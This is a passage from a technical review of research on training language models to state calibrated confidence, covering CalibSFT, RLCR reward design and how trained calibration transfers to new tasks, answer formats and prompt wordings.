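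A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then read only the reasoning and estimated how uncertain the answer was. Given about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, it had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence. *Read Your Own Mind* concludes that DeepSeek cannot directly access its uncertainty and has to write out alternatives before it can judge between them. If so, SaySelf's explanations could help simply by giving the model room to list other answers.

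The experiment is stronger evidence that listing alternatives helps than that the model lacks an internal signal. The correlation between the two models' scores was only 0.57, so they often disagreed about particular answers, and GPT-4o-mini could have used its own knowledge of the subject. Poor stated confidence also doesn't show that the signal is missing, because the model may have it but fail to put it into words, as the probe on Cacioli's fine-tuned Gemma suggested.

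*When Words Fall Short* gives stronger evidence that stated confidence leaves out some information about whether an answer is right. It compares a model trained by reinforcement learning to state its confidence with a separate *estimator*, a full language model trained to predict from a question and response whether the answer is right. The estimator's AUROC was 0.161 higher on the kind of question used in training and 0.078 higher on other kinds. Earlier comparisons had favored stated confidence, apparently because researchers overfitted the estimators by training them for too long. However, training changed all of the estimator's weights, so the estimator may have learned to detect errors in ways the answering model couldn't.

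In the same paper, the estimator did worse on most measures when it read responses from a model trained to assess its own confidence in writing. One proposed explanation is that the self-assessment dilutes the useful signals in the original reasoning and adds noise. The responses being compared came from differently trained models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added text, but it is a reason not to assume that more commentary always makes errors easier to detect.

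Guo and colleagues looked for a confidence signal inside a model before and after using reinforcement learning to train it to state its confidence. Training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, with almost no change in accuracy. Most of the model's internal representations changed little, but those at the point where it writes the confidence number became more clearly ordered from low to high confidence. Guo and colleagues infer that training sharpened a signal already present. That is plausible, but the evidence for an earlier signal is indirect, because before training the model tended to give high numbers for both right and wrong answers.

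They also trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning wherever it was uncertain of a fact, so that software could search for evidence before the model gave its answer. After training, the system flagged 576 of 653 wrong answers for a search, compared with 128 of 848 before. This is close to the test of supplying the missing fact, but a search might help at any point in the reasoning. A stricter test would compare searches at the marker with searches at random points in the same reasoning.

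## Supervised training before reinforcement learning in reasoning models, 2026

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward can depend on the stated confidence as well as the answer, but training can only reinforce confidences that the model already states at least occasionally, and small reasoning models hardly ever state low ones. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed CalibSFT, a stage of supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts.

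### A few high values

Wang and colleagues found that under 5% of the confidences stated by Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B were below 50%. On mathematics problems, these models stated one of a few high figures even for most of their wrong answers.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that six models each used only 15 to 28 different values when asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 in 68.4% of cases. In Sánchez's tests of models from six companies, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) came with a confidence above 80%, though a provisional regrading reduced that share to about half.

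However, the six models in *Rescaling confidence* had fairly high AUROCs despite using few confidence values, so they could still rank right answers above wrong ones fairly well. Michael and colleagues found that the average correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right was 0.94 for five large reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the other models they tested. The problem that CalibSFT addresses is therefore probably most serious in small reasoning models.

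### A reward for the answer and the confidence

The reinforcement learning method at the center of the experiments is RLCR, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. With z = 1 for a right answer, z = 0 for a wrong one and c for the stated confidence, its reward is z − (c − z)², or one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

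$$p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence c = p, and that expected reward is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be correct. SaySelf's reward lacked this incentive to choose the likeliest answer.

Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, cannot replace the squared error here. With the logarithmic score, a hopeless answer stated at 0% confidence would earn 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right, correctly stated at 50%, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would therefore do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) does use a logarithmic score, but in the version that Wang and colleagues tested, the model first learns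 to answer accurately, and the confidence training that follows does not change its reasoning.

RLCR can work well without a supervised stage. Damani and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and got an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 when they rewarded only accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, they first ran a short supervised stage on 500 solutions with comments on their uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. On unfamiliar tasks, this reduced ECE from 0.25 to 0.18 but also lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect that the supervised stage made the model forget some of what it knew.

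### Why rare confidences stay rare

For each question, the training software samples a group of responses and raises the probability of those with rewards above the group's average. Wang and colleagues used groups of eight. If all eight responses state at least 90% confidence, the group contains no evidence that stating 40% would have earned a higher reward. If one does state 40%, the model learns from it, but such responses are too rare to change its behavior quickly.

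To express this as a formula, suppose the model chooses among K possible confidences. Let π_i be the probability that it states the i-th, η_i the raw score behind that probability, u_i the expected reward for stating it, and J the model's average reward over all K. The gradient for that raw score is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

As in ConfTuner's gradient, the factor in front makes the gradient small for any confidence that the model rarely states. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% with probability 0.98 and 40% with probability 0.02. The expected reward is about 0.30 higher for stating 40% than for stating 95%, but the gradient for stating 40% is only about 0.006. If the model stated the two confidences equally often, the gradient would be 0.076, about 13 times as large.

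Cross-entropy doesn't have this weakness, which is the main argument for putting a supervised stage first.

During training without CalibSFT, eight responses to the same question contained fewer than 5.3 different confidence values on average. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

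Wang and colleagues report that AUROC fell during training under three reinforcement learning methods, and conclude that the model learned to lower its average confidence without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. Their test results don't support a conclusion that strong. On mathematics, RLCR alone raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824. The training figures may look worse because the software discards questions whose eight answers are all right or all wrong, which are probably the easiest to rank.

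### A label between the success rate and the mark

CalibSFT needs a confidence label for each training response. Success rates can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question, and right-or-wrong marks ignore its difficulty, so Wang and colleagues combine the two:

$$c^* = \lambda q + (1-\lambda)z$$

Here q is the model's success rate on the question, z is 1 if this answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and λ is the weight on q. Suppose the model gets a question right in 20 of 50 attempts, so q = 0.4. With λ = 0.5, each right answer gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, and each wrong one gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2.

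| Weight on the success rate | Label for a right answer | Label for a wrong answer | Mean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| λ = 0.5 | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| λ = 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The mixed label averages 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, which equals the success rate q. This holds for any λ because the right-or-wrong marks also average q. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that the mixed label doesn't change the best single confidence for a question under a proper scoring rule.

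The proof has limited bearing on CalibSFT's training, which uses cross-entropy on the digits of the label rather than a proper scoring rule on the stated confidence. If the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones on this question, it will learn to output "0.70" 40% of the time and "0.20" 60% of the time, and greedy decoding will produce "0.20". If it can distinguish them perfectly, it will state "0.70" for answers that are always right. The later reinforcement learning scores the confidence the model states, so it can in principle correct both errors.

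### Equal numbers of every label

Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of 36,915 mathematics problems, about 1.85 million in total. Because 61% of the confidence labels were exactly 0 or 1, training on all the responses would have taught Qwen3-8B to favor those two values. The researchers therefore drew 349 responses for each of the 100 label values, for a training set of 34,900. The values run from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 and skip 0.50, because wrong answers get at most 0.49 and right answers at least 0.51.

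Balancing the labels also biases them. For problems that the model solves 10% of the time, right answers get a label of 0.55 and wrong ones 0.05. The balanced set contains equal numbers of each, so the mean label is 0.30. For problems it solves 90% of the time, the mean label is 0.70. The training set therefore pulls confidence towards the middle. Problems that the model always solves, which are common in practice, supply only 1% of the examples.

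All labels below 50% belong to wrong answers, so the training set has to include wrong answers. Hager and colleagues had the same need for low labels, and some of their smaller models became less accurate after training on wrong answers. CalibSFT instead uses a loss with two parts:

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{reasoning and answer}}^{\text{right answers only}} + \beta\,L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{all answers}}$$

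Each part of the loss is an average cross-entropy per token, and β is 0.5. The model learns to state low confidence after a wrong answer, but the loss does not train it to reproduce the reasoning that led to that answer.

In comparisons of several losses on mathematics, averaging the loss separately over the confidence tokens and the rest of the response improved calibration most. With a single average over every token of every response, the few confidence tokens had little weight relative to the long reasoning, and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.277. Separate averages reduced ECE to 0.169. Also excluding the reasoning and answers of wrong responses from the loss reduced it to 0.142 but hardly changed accuracy (58.46% before, 58.51% after).

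Training on the confidence tokens alone cut accuracy to 43.6%. Accuracy had risen when Jang and colleagues trained on confidence alone, so the effect evidently depends on the model or the training setup.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets from other areas, including trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. The table gives averages over each group, with ECE and AUROC multiplied by 100:

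| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 34.36 | 71.90 | 45.4% | 46.94 | 65.71 |
| Reinforcement learning for accuracy only | 64.2% | 31.52 | 73.16 | 43.9% | 51.52 | 64.19 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 14.23 | 79.93 | 46.4% | 25.49 | 61.20 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 14.46 | 82.36 | 44.0% | 31.17 | 69.38 |
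| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 8.59 | 86.32 | 45.7% | 18.20 | 71.31 |

Supervised training alone matched RLCR's calibration on mathematics and beat it on the other tasks. On those other tasks, however, AUROC fell below the untrained model's. The model's stated confidences were more suitable overall, but it was worse at giving higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Adding RLCR raised AUROC above the untrained model's. The combination has the best ECE and AUROC in both halves of the table, and it avoids the drop in accuracy that Damani and colleagues saw after their supervised stage.

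CalibSFT alone worsened calibration on some easy tasks. Untrained Qwen3-8B solved about 94% of the GSM8K problems, with an ECE of 0.034. After CalibSFT, its accuracy was the same, but its ECE rose to 0.306. The pull towards the middle of the scale would explain this, because high confidence is almost always justified on GSM8K. RLCR then lowered the ECE to 0.028.

On the other tasks, calibration was still poor after both stages. Adding CalibSFT to RLCR lowered the average Brier score from 0.311 to 0.232, only slightly better than the 0.25 for stating 50% every time. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, the ECE was still 0.309, down from 0.524.

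The gains extended beyond RLCR. Wang and colleagues ran five reinforcement learning methods with and without CalibSFT, which improved average ECE, Brier score and AUROC for every method, both on mathematics and on the other tasks. ECE fell in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and test set. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 on the other tasks. Repeating two of the methods with three random seeds gave similar results, and the benefit also held for Gemma4-E2B and in all four confidence formats.

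One test measured how many answers a user could accept while limiting the error rate. The researchers used half the questions to set a confidence threshold such that, with 95% probability, no more than 10% of the answers above it would be wrong. On mathematics, 31.4% of answers from the model trained with RLCR alone could be accepted, and adding CalibSFT raised the share to 62.6%. On the other tasks, the limit was 20% wrong answers. No threshold met that limit for RLCR alone, but adding CalibSFT meant 20.3% of answers could be accepted.

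### Changing the mixture and the balance

To choose λ, Wang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 5,400 responses and success rates from ten samples per question. They tested the models after the supervised stage, before any reinforcement learning. All scores are multiplied by 100:

| λ | Mathematics: AUROC | Other tasks: AUROC | Mathematics: Brier | Other tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
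| 0 (right-or-wrong mark) | 68.1 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 38.9 |
| 0.25 | 78.0 | 66.9 | 18.8 | 29.9 |
| 0.5 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 17.7 | 30.8 |
| 0.75 | 75.9 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 28.4 |
| 1 (success rate) | 73.3 | 57.2 | 19.9 | 35.7 |

Both pure labels did worse than the mixtures on nearly every measure. The poor result for λ = 0 is expected from cross-entropy training on labels of 0% and 100%. The equal mixture, λ = 0.5, puts the largest weight on the success rate that still gives every right answer a higher label than every wrong one. With λ = 0.75, a right answer to a question with a 10% success rate gets a label of 32.5%, while a wrong answer to one with a 90% success rate gets 67.5%.

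The advantage of mixing may depend on the questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* describes supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B on factual questions, with labels from a probe and no reinforcement learning afterwards. Labeling each response with its own probe score cut ECE on unseen factual sets from 0.542 to 0.113. Labeling every response to a question with the average probe score over 20 responses cut it to 0.099. The probe barely distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, so separate labels could add little.

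The smaller experiment also casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' explanation that AUROC on other tasks fell in the main experiment, from 0.657 to 0.612, because supervised training has limited generalization. In the smaller experiment, the model trained with λ = 0.5 had an AUROC of 0.678 on the same tasks, higher than the untrained model's. Supervised training therefore apparently does not always cause a fall, although this model was trained on different data and for 80 steps instead of 180.

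The evidence for balancing the labels is weaker than the evidence for mixing them. These are the results on mathematics after the supervised stage:

| Training labels | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Share of answers with the three most common confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 14.23 | 17.30 | 79.92 | 47.1% |
| Unbalanced | 16.41 | 16.64 | 81.74 | 92.3% |

Balancing made the model use far more of the confidence scale, but the unbalanced version had the better Brier score and AUROC. The argument for balancing is that reinforcement learning benefits from starting with a wider range of confidences. Testing this would require running reinforcement learning from both versions, but the published comparison covers only the supervised stage. The final results therefore show that CalibSFT as a whole helps, but not how much balancing contributes.

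### Compute, small models and checkable answers

Wang and colleagues put the fine-tuning itself at 8.8 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for RLCR. But sampling 50 responses per question took another 147 GPU-hours, so the first use of CalibSFT more than doubles the total. Developers can reuse the responses for other reinforcement learning runs on the same model, and sampling ten responses per question instead of 50 takes only about 32 GPU-hours. A longer RLCR run with the same extra compute would have been a useful control, and might have closed part of the gap.

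The method also needs a reliable way to grade answers. All the training problems were mathematical, and a program could check each answer against a reference. Legal opinions and business plans can't be checked this way, and grading errors would affect both the success rate and the right-or-wrong part of the label.

The preprint that introduced CalibSFT reports tests on only two small open-weight models. Larger models may need it less. Claude Opus 4.6 already used the full confidence range in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, so a developer starting from such a model would have more low confidences to reward from the beginning.

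Other researchers have changed the reward instead of the starting model. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that making confidence match correctness directly can interfere with learning to reason. Its reward encourages the model to state higher confidence partway through solutions that are more likely to succeed. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two methods that compare several responses. One, ORCE, rewards confidences that rank questions by the model's success rate. These rewards target ranking more directly than RLCR's does, but they still depend on the model already stating different confidences, so CalibSFT might help them too.

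### What model developers report

At least one company that sells language models, Cohere, has published experiments on training verbalized confidence. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) at Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. They first used a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach only the output format, then trained calibration entirely through reinforcement learning.

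They use both success rates and right-or-wrong marks by asking the model for two confidences. The model states the first after seeing the question but before reasoning, and the reward compares it with the success rate. The model states the second after answering, and the reward compares it with whether the answer was right. CalibSFT's mixed label instead combines both measures in one number. DCPO, one of the five reinforcement learning methods in Wang and colleagues' tests, uses the same kind of mixture as its reward target.

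On a set of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE was 52.5% lower than with the best single-confidence method, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. Finlay and colleagues found that matching each confidence to its own target helped most on tasks unlike the training data. Their research experiments don't establish that Cohere trains its commercial models this way.

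In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried training models to state percentages but published no scores for it. Neither paper reveals whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google now train their leading models to state calibrated confidence. Some of those models are well calibrated, which could be the result of such training or of something else in their development.

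## What carries over to new tasks, subjects and question forms

Developers have to train models to state confidence using questions with known answers, such as trivia and school mathematics, but people ask models about many other things. A law firm's questions can differ from the training questions in subject, average difficulty, answer format (a paragraph instead of a letter) and how the prompt asks for confidence. Most experiments change several of these factors at once, so a poor result on a new test set doesn't show which change caused it.

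*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) gives enough results to separate some of the effects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on questions from MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple choice, mostly with ten options), GSM8K and TriviaQA. They then tested the models on new questions from those sets and on three sets not used in training, which were MetaMedQA (medical cases), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and a two-option version of TruthfulQA.

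### Rating one answer and choosing between two questions

Steyvers and colleagues trained models on two tasks, separately and together. In one, the model answers a question and states a confidence between 0 and 1. In the other, it sees two questions, picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly, and then answers both.

For stated confidence, they sample ten answers and label the most common one with its agreement rate. They first correct that rate with an answer key, much as Hager and colleagues did, so 80% agreement on MMLU-Pro might become a label of 35%. Adding random noise of up to five points to each label made GPT state 81 different confidences on TriviaQA instead of 12, but did not measurably change ECE or AUROC. For the comparison task, the label is the question with the higher agreement rate.

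When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT on raw agreement rates instead, its AUROC was about the same, but its ECE on the training subjects was between 0.23 and 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08. The model therefore learned how to rank its answers from the agreement rates and what level of confidence to state from the answer key. Over the full datasets, GPT's raw agreement rates had an ECE of 0.29 on MMLU-Pro and 0.08 on TriviaQA, so a correction fitted to one subject may not suit another.

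### Results in medicine and law

These are the scores before and after training on stated confidence with all three training sets combined:

| Test set | GPT: accuracy | GPT: ECE | GPT: AUROC | Llama: accuracy | Llama: ECE | Llama: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30% → 33% | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 38% → 43% | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.71 |
| GSM8K | 21% → 20% | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 30% → 26% | 0.66 → 0.05 | 0.62 → 0.84 |
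| TriviaQA | 49% → 48% | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 64% → 67% | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA (new) | 69% → 68% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 62% → 62% | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| LegalBench (new) | 58% → 62% | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 56% → 52% | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 81% → 78% | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 80% → 82% | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |

AUROC rose on every set, but by less on most of the new ones. Calibration improved in medicine and law and got worse on TruthfulQA. Accuracy changed little overall, so better answers don't explain the gains in AUROC. Medicine and law were not entirely new subjects, however, because MMLU-Pro includes questions on health and law.

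The large falls in ECE on the training subjects are partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues discarded many questions on which all ten samples agreed, to get a more even spread of agreement rates. This lowered GPT's accuracy from 84% to 56% on TriviaQA and from 46% to 23% on GSM8K. Before training, GPT's accuracy and ECE sum to 91–96% on all six sets, which suggests that its average confidence was in that range whatever the subject. A model that states 91% confidence on the full TriviaQA set would have an ECE of about 0.07, not 0.42.

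The same arithmetic explains why untrained GPT looked well calibrated on TruthfulQA. It happened to get 81% of the questions right, but it had not adjusted its confidence to them.

### Why a change in difficulty breaks calibration

Suppose a model has some internal sign of doubt, which appears with 20% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Half of its answers to the training questions are right, and it learns to state the correct confidence with and without the sign. It then answers harder questions and gets only 20% right, but the sign works exactly as before:

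| | 100 training questions | 100 harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of doubt: model states 73% | 40 of 55 right (73%) | 16 of 40 right (40%) |
| Sign of doubt: model states 22% | 10 of 45 right (22%) | 4 of 60 right (7%) |
| ECE | 0 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The ranking is as good as before, because a right answer is still just as likely to come without the sign. But wrong answers are now more common, so they make up a larger share of both the answers with the sign and those without it. If the questions were easier and the model got 80% right, it would be underconfident by the same average amount.

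If a is the accuracy on the training questions, a′ the accuracy on the new ones and p the stated confidence, the correct confidence p′ is given by

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}$$

A user who can estimate a′ from a few graded answers can therefore correct this kind of error. The formula assumes that the sign of doubt accompanies the same share of right answers in both sets, and the same share of wrong answers. A model may also detect that the new questions are harder and lower its confidence on its own.

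Results from models trained on only one dataset show both effects. These are for GPT, with training accuracy estimated from test questions drawn in the same way:

| Trained on (accuracy) | Tested on (accuracy after training) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (23%) | MMLU-Pro (26%) | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA (56%) | MMLU-Pro (26%) | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro (31%) | GSM8K (19%) | 0.16 | 0.61 |
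| TriviaQA (56%) | GSM8K (6%) | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (31%) | TriviaQA (49%) | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K (23%) | TriviaQA (51%) | 0.10 | 0.71 |

On GSM8K, the model trained on trivia ranked its answers about as well as the one trained on MMLU-Pro, but its ECE was more than twice as high. Trivia was much easier for GPT than GSM8K, so the trivia training labels were higher. Training on trivia also widened this gap in difficulty by cutting GPT's accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%.

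Training on harder questions and testing on easier ones worked better. After training on MMLU-Pro, GPT had an ECE of only 0.04 on TriviaQA. Its average confidence there must therefore have been at least 45%, well above the average of about 31% in its training data, so it had evidently learned more than what average confidence to state.

The transfer from GSM8K to MMLU-Pro comes closest to testing new subjects alone, because accuracy was similar on both. Calibration remained good, with an error of 0.08 compared with 0.05 for a model trained on MMLU-Pro. The AUROC was 0.62, lower than that model's 0.68 but clearly above the 0.52 before training.

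### New answer formats

Going from GSM8K to MMLU-Pro also changes the answer from a whole number to a letter. A change of format can alter the right level of confidence even when the subject stays the same, because it changes how often a guess succeeds. A model that can only guess should state about 10% confidence with ten options and 50% with two. A model that learned low confidences on ten-option questions could therefore be underconfident on a two-option test such as this version of TruthfulQA. This may explain part of the rise in ECE on TruthfulQA, although the misconceptions in its questions may also contribute.

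Kapoor and colleagues used MMLU questions with and without the answer options, which better isolates the effect of question format. Most of the skill carried over, though their temperature scaling may have hidden confidence that was too high or too low overall.

### From rating to comparing, and back

Choosing between two questions is a new way of asking for confidence. If a model rates each answer by consulting some internal estimate, it should be able to use the same estimate to compare two questions. The table gives averages over the three new test sets. The comparison score is the share of pairs in which the model picked the question it went on to answer correctly, counting only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, so 0.5 is guessing:

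| Model | Training | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | None | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GPT | Stated confidence | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT | Comparison | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| GPT | Both | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Llama | None | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Llama | Stated confidence | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Llama | Comparison | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
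| Llama | Both | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Training on one task produced little or no improvement on the other. GPT's comparison score appears to rise slightly after training on stated confidence, but the change was zero when Steyvers and colleagues pooled all the pairs (95% interval −0.02 to 0.03).

They conclude that the model learns the two tasks as separate routines rather than as two expressions of one uncertainty signal. That is possible, but the tasks also differ in timing. The model states its confidence after writing an answer, whereas it chooses between two questions before answering either. Training on the first task may teach it to judge an answer it can read, which would not help it choose between questions it hasn't answered yet. Asking the model to choose after it has answered both questions would distinguish between these explanations.

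Smaller changes in the way of asking do less harm, such as the switch from numbers to words in the *ConfTuner* experiments.

Training on both tasks gave the best stated confidence on average for both models. On LegalBench, Llama's ECE fell to 0.03 and its AUROC rose to 0.71. For comparisons, joint training helped GPT but left Llama slightly worse than training on comparisons alone. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that practising both tasks encourages a shared representation of uncertainty. The joint training set was presumably also larger, so ruling out a benefit from more data would require a control with the same number of examples of a single task.

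### Rewording the prompt

A confidence estimate is of little use if it changes whenever someone rephrases the request. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested for such changes by using ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", while keeping the question fixed. They compared ten sources of confidence in 11 language models. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across versions that produce the same answer.

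Rewording changed stated confidence by only one or two percentage points, giving scores of 0.99 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.98 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. But these models had no special training in stating confidence, and a model that always printed "95%" would score a perfect 1 because its stated confidence would never change.

Xia and colleagues guard against this with a second measure, sensitivity, which compares the confidence gap between answers that differ in meaning with the gap between answers that mean the same thing. Stated confidence scored only 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, so the models stated nearly the same confidence whatever their answer.

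Some of the other methods involved training for confidence, but none trained the language model to state it. One was SAPLMA, a probe that learns from right-or-wrong marks and reads the model's activations at the end of the answer. On SciQ its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.64 for stated confidence, but its robustness was lower, at 0.89. A fine-tuned model that uses more of the confidence scale might likewise be more sensitive to wording, simply because its confidence can vary more. The rewordings were also mild, and Xia and colleagues note that larger changes are hard to make without altering the prompt's meaning.

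### Fine-tuning for something else afterwards

Companies often adapt a finished model to their own work through further supervised fine-tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines how this affects 12 measures of confidence in six models, fine-tuned for English–Afrikaans translation, question answering or school mathematics. All 12 measures use token probabilities, differences between repeated outputs, or both. The models had not been trained for confidence and did not state how confident they were.

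The experiment scores each measure by discarding the least confident outputs first and tracking the average quality of the rest. The score is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. It measures discrimination, although the paper calls it calibration. The score fell in 112 of 216 combinations of measure, model and task and rose in the other 104. It also dropped by as much as 0.29 between consecutive passes through the training data.

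The near-even split is doubtful. High token entropy means that a model spreads its probability over many tokens, which is a sign of low confidence, so token entropy and token probability should improve or worsen together. In the published results, they move in opposite directions by almost the same amount in all 18 combinations of model and task. For BART, an older Facebook model, the changes on question answering are +0.626 for token probability and −0.638 for token entropy. This pattern would be expected if high entropy had been counted as high confidence, and that error would produce a roughly even split whatever effect fine-tuning had. By average token probability alone, ranking improved in 13 of the 18 cases, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

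The experiment gives stronger grounds for caution about token probabilities, which tended to rise during fine-tuning whether or not the outputs improved. Stated confidence may not behave the same way. It is more likely to become outdated because later training changes which questions the model gets right, as trivia training did with GPT's arithmetic. To test this, researchers would need to train a model to state its confidence, fine-tune it on ordinary data without confidence labels, and measure its calibration again.

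### The transfer results side by side

Negative changes in ECE and positive changes in AUROC are improvements. Each figure is an average over the models tested and, unless a cell has two figures, over the test sets. The starting point is the untrained model's stated confidence, except for GPT-3, where it is the token probability of the answer, and for Kapoor and colleagues, who used the probability of a "yes" token throughout.

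| Experiment | Trained on | Tested on | Change in ECE | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Addition and subtraction | Multi-answer; Multiply-divide | −0.17; +0.10 | |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Mixture of 16 datasets | Programming | −0.13 | +0.22 |
| *ConfTuner* | HotpotQA | Four other question sets | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, with ConfTuner's loss | TriviaQA | Three other factual sets | −0.42 | +0.10 |
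| Jang and colleagues | School mathematics | Harder mathematics and school science | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| Wang and colleagues, CalibSFT only | Mathematics | Eight sets from other areas | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Wang and colleagues, CalibSFT then RLCR | Mathematics | Eight sets from other areas | −0.29 | +0.06 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Stated confidence on three sets | Stated confidence in medicine, law and TruthfulQA | −0.07 | +0.06 |
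| Steyvers and colleagues | Comparison on three sets | Stated confidence on the same new sets | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Stated confidence on three sets | Comparison on the same new sets | | +0.01 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Both tasks on three sets | Stated confidence on the same new sets | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Xia and colleagues | No training to state confidence | Ten wordings of the instructions | | |
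| *Confident in a Confidence Score* | Translation, question answering or mathematics, without confidence labels | The same tasks | | |

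## Does the model report its own knowledge or the difficulty of the question?

Whether trained confidence carries over to a new subject depends partly on what the model has learned to base it on. A model that only recognizes hard questions can still rank its answers fairly well by how likely they are to be right. This confidence is useful, but someone else who knew the subject could provide it just as well, and it can't be used to tell which of two answers to the same question is right.

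### Difficulty, consistency and correctness

Trained confidence could follow any of these signals, or a mixture of them:

- **Difficulty:** how often people or models in general get the question wrong.
- **Consistency:** how strongly this model favors one answer, and so how often it would repeat itself if asked again.
- **Correctness:** whether the answer it has just given is right.

On most questions the signals agree. Nearly every model names Paris as the capital of France, does so every time, and is right. They come apart on less typical questions:

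| Question | Confidence based on difficulty | Confidence based on consistency | Confidence based on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most models fail, but this one always gives the right answer | Low | High | High |
| Most models succeed, but this one always gives the same wrong answer | High | High | Low |
| Most models fail, and this one always gives the same wrong answer | Low | High | Low |
| Most models succeed, but this one gives many different answers, and the latest is right | High | Low | High |

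Changing the model's answer also helps to separate these possibilities. Suppose someone replaces "Canberra" with "Sydney" before the model states its confidence. A model that tracks difficulty should state the same figure as before, and one that tracks correctness should state a lower figure. A model that tracks consistency could do either, depending on whether it tracks how much its answers vary overall or how often it would answer "Sydney".

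Another test is to have a different model predict the original model's errors. The second model should estimate difficulty about as well as the original, but it cannot directly observe the original's consistency. The model with more knowledge of the subject should be better at predicting correctness, no matter which model wrote the answer. A model can therefore assess its own answers accurately without any special knowledge of itself.

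### Swapping the answers and the models

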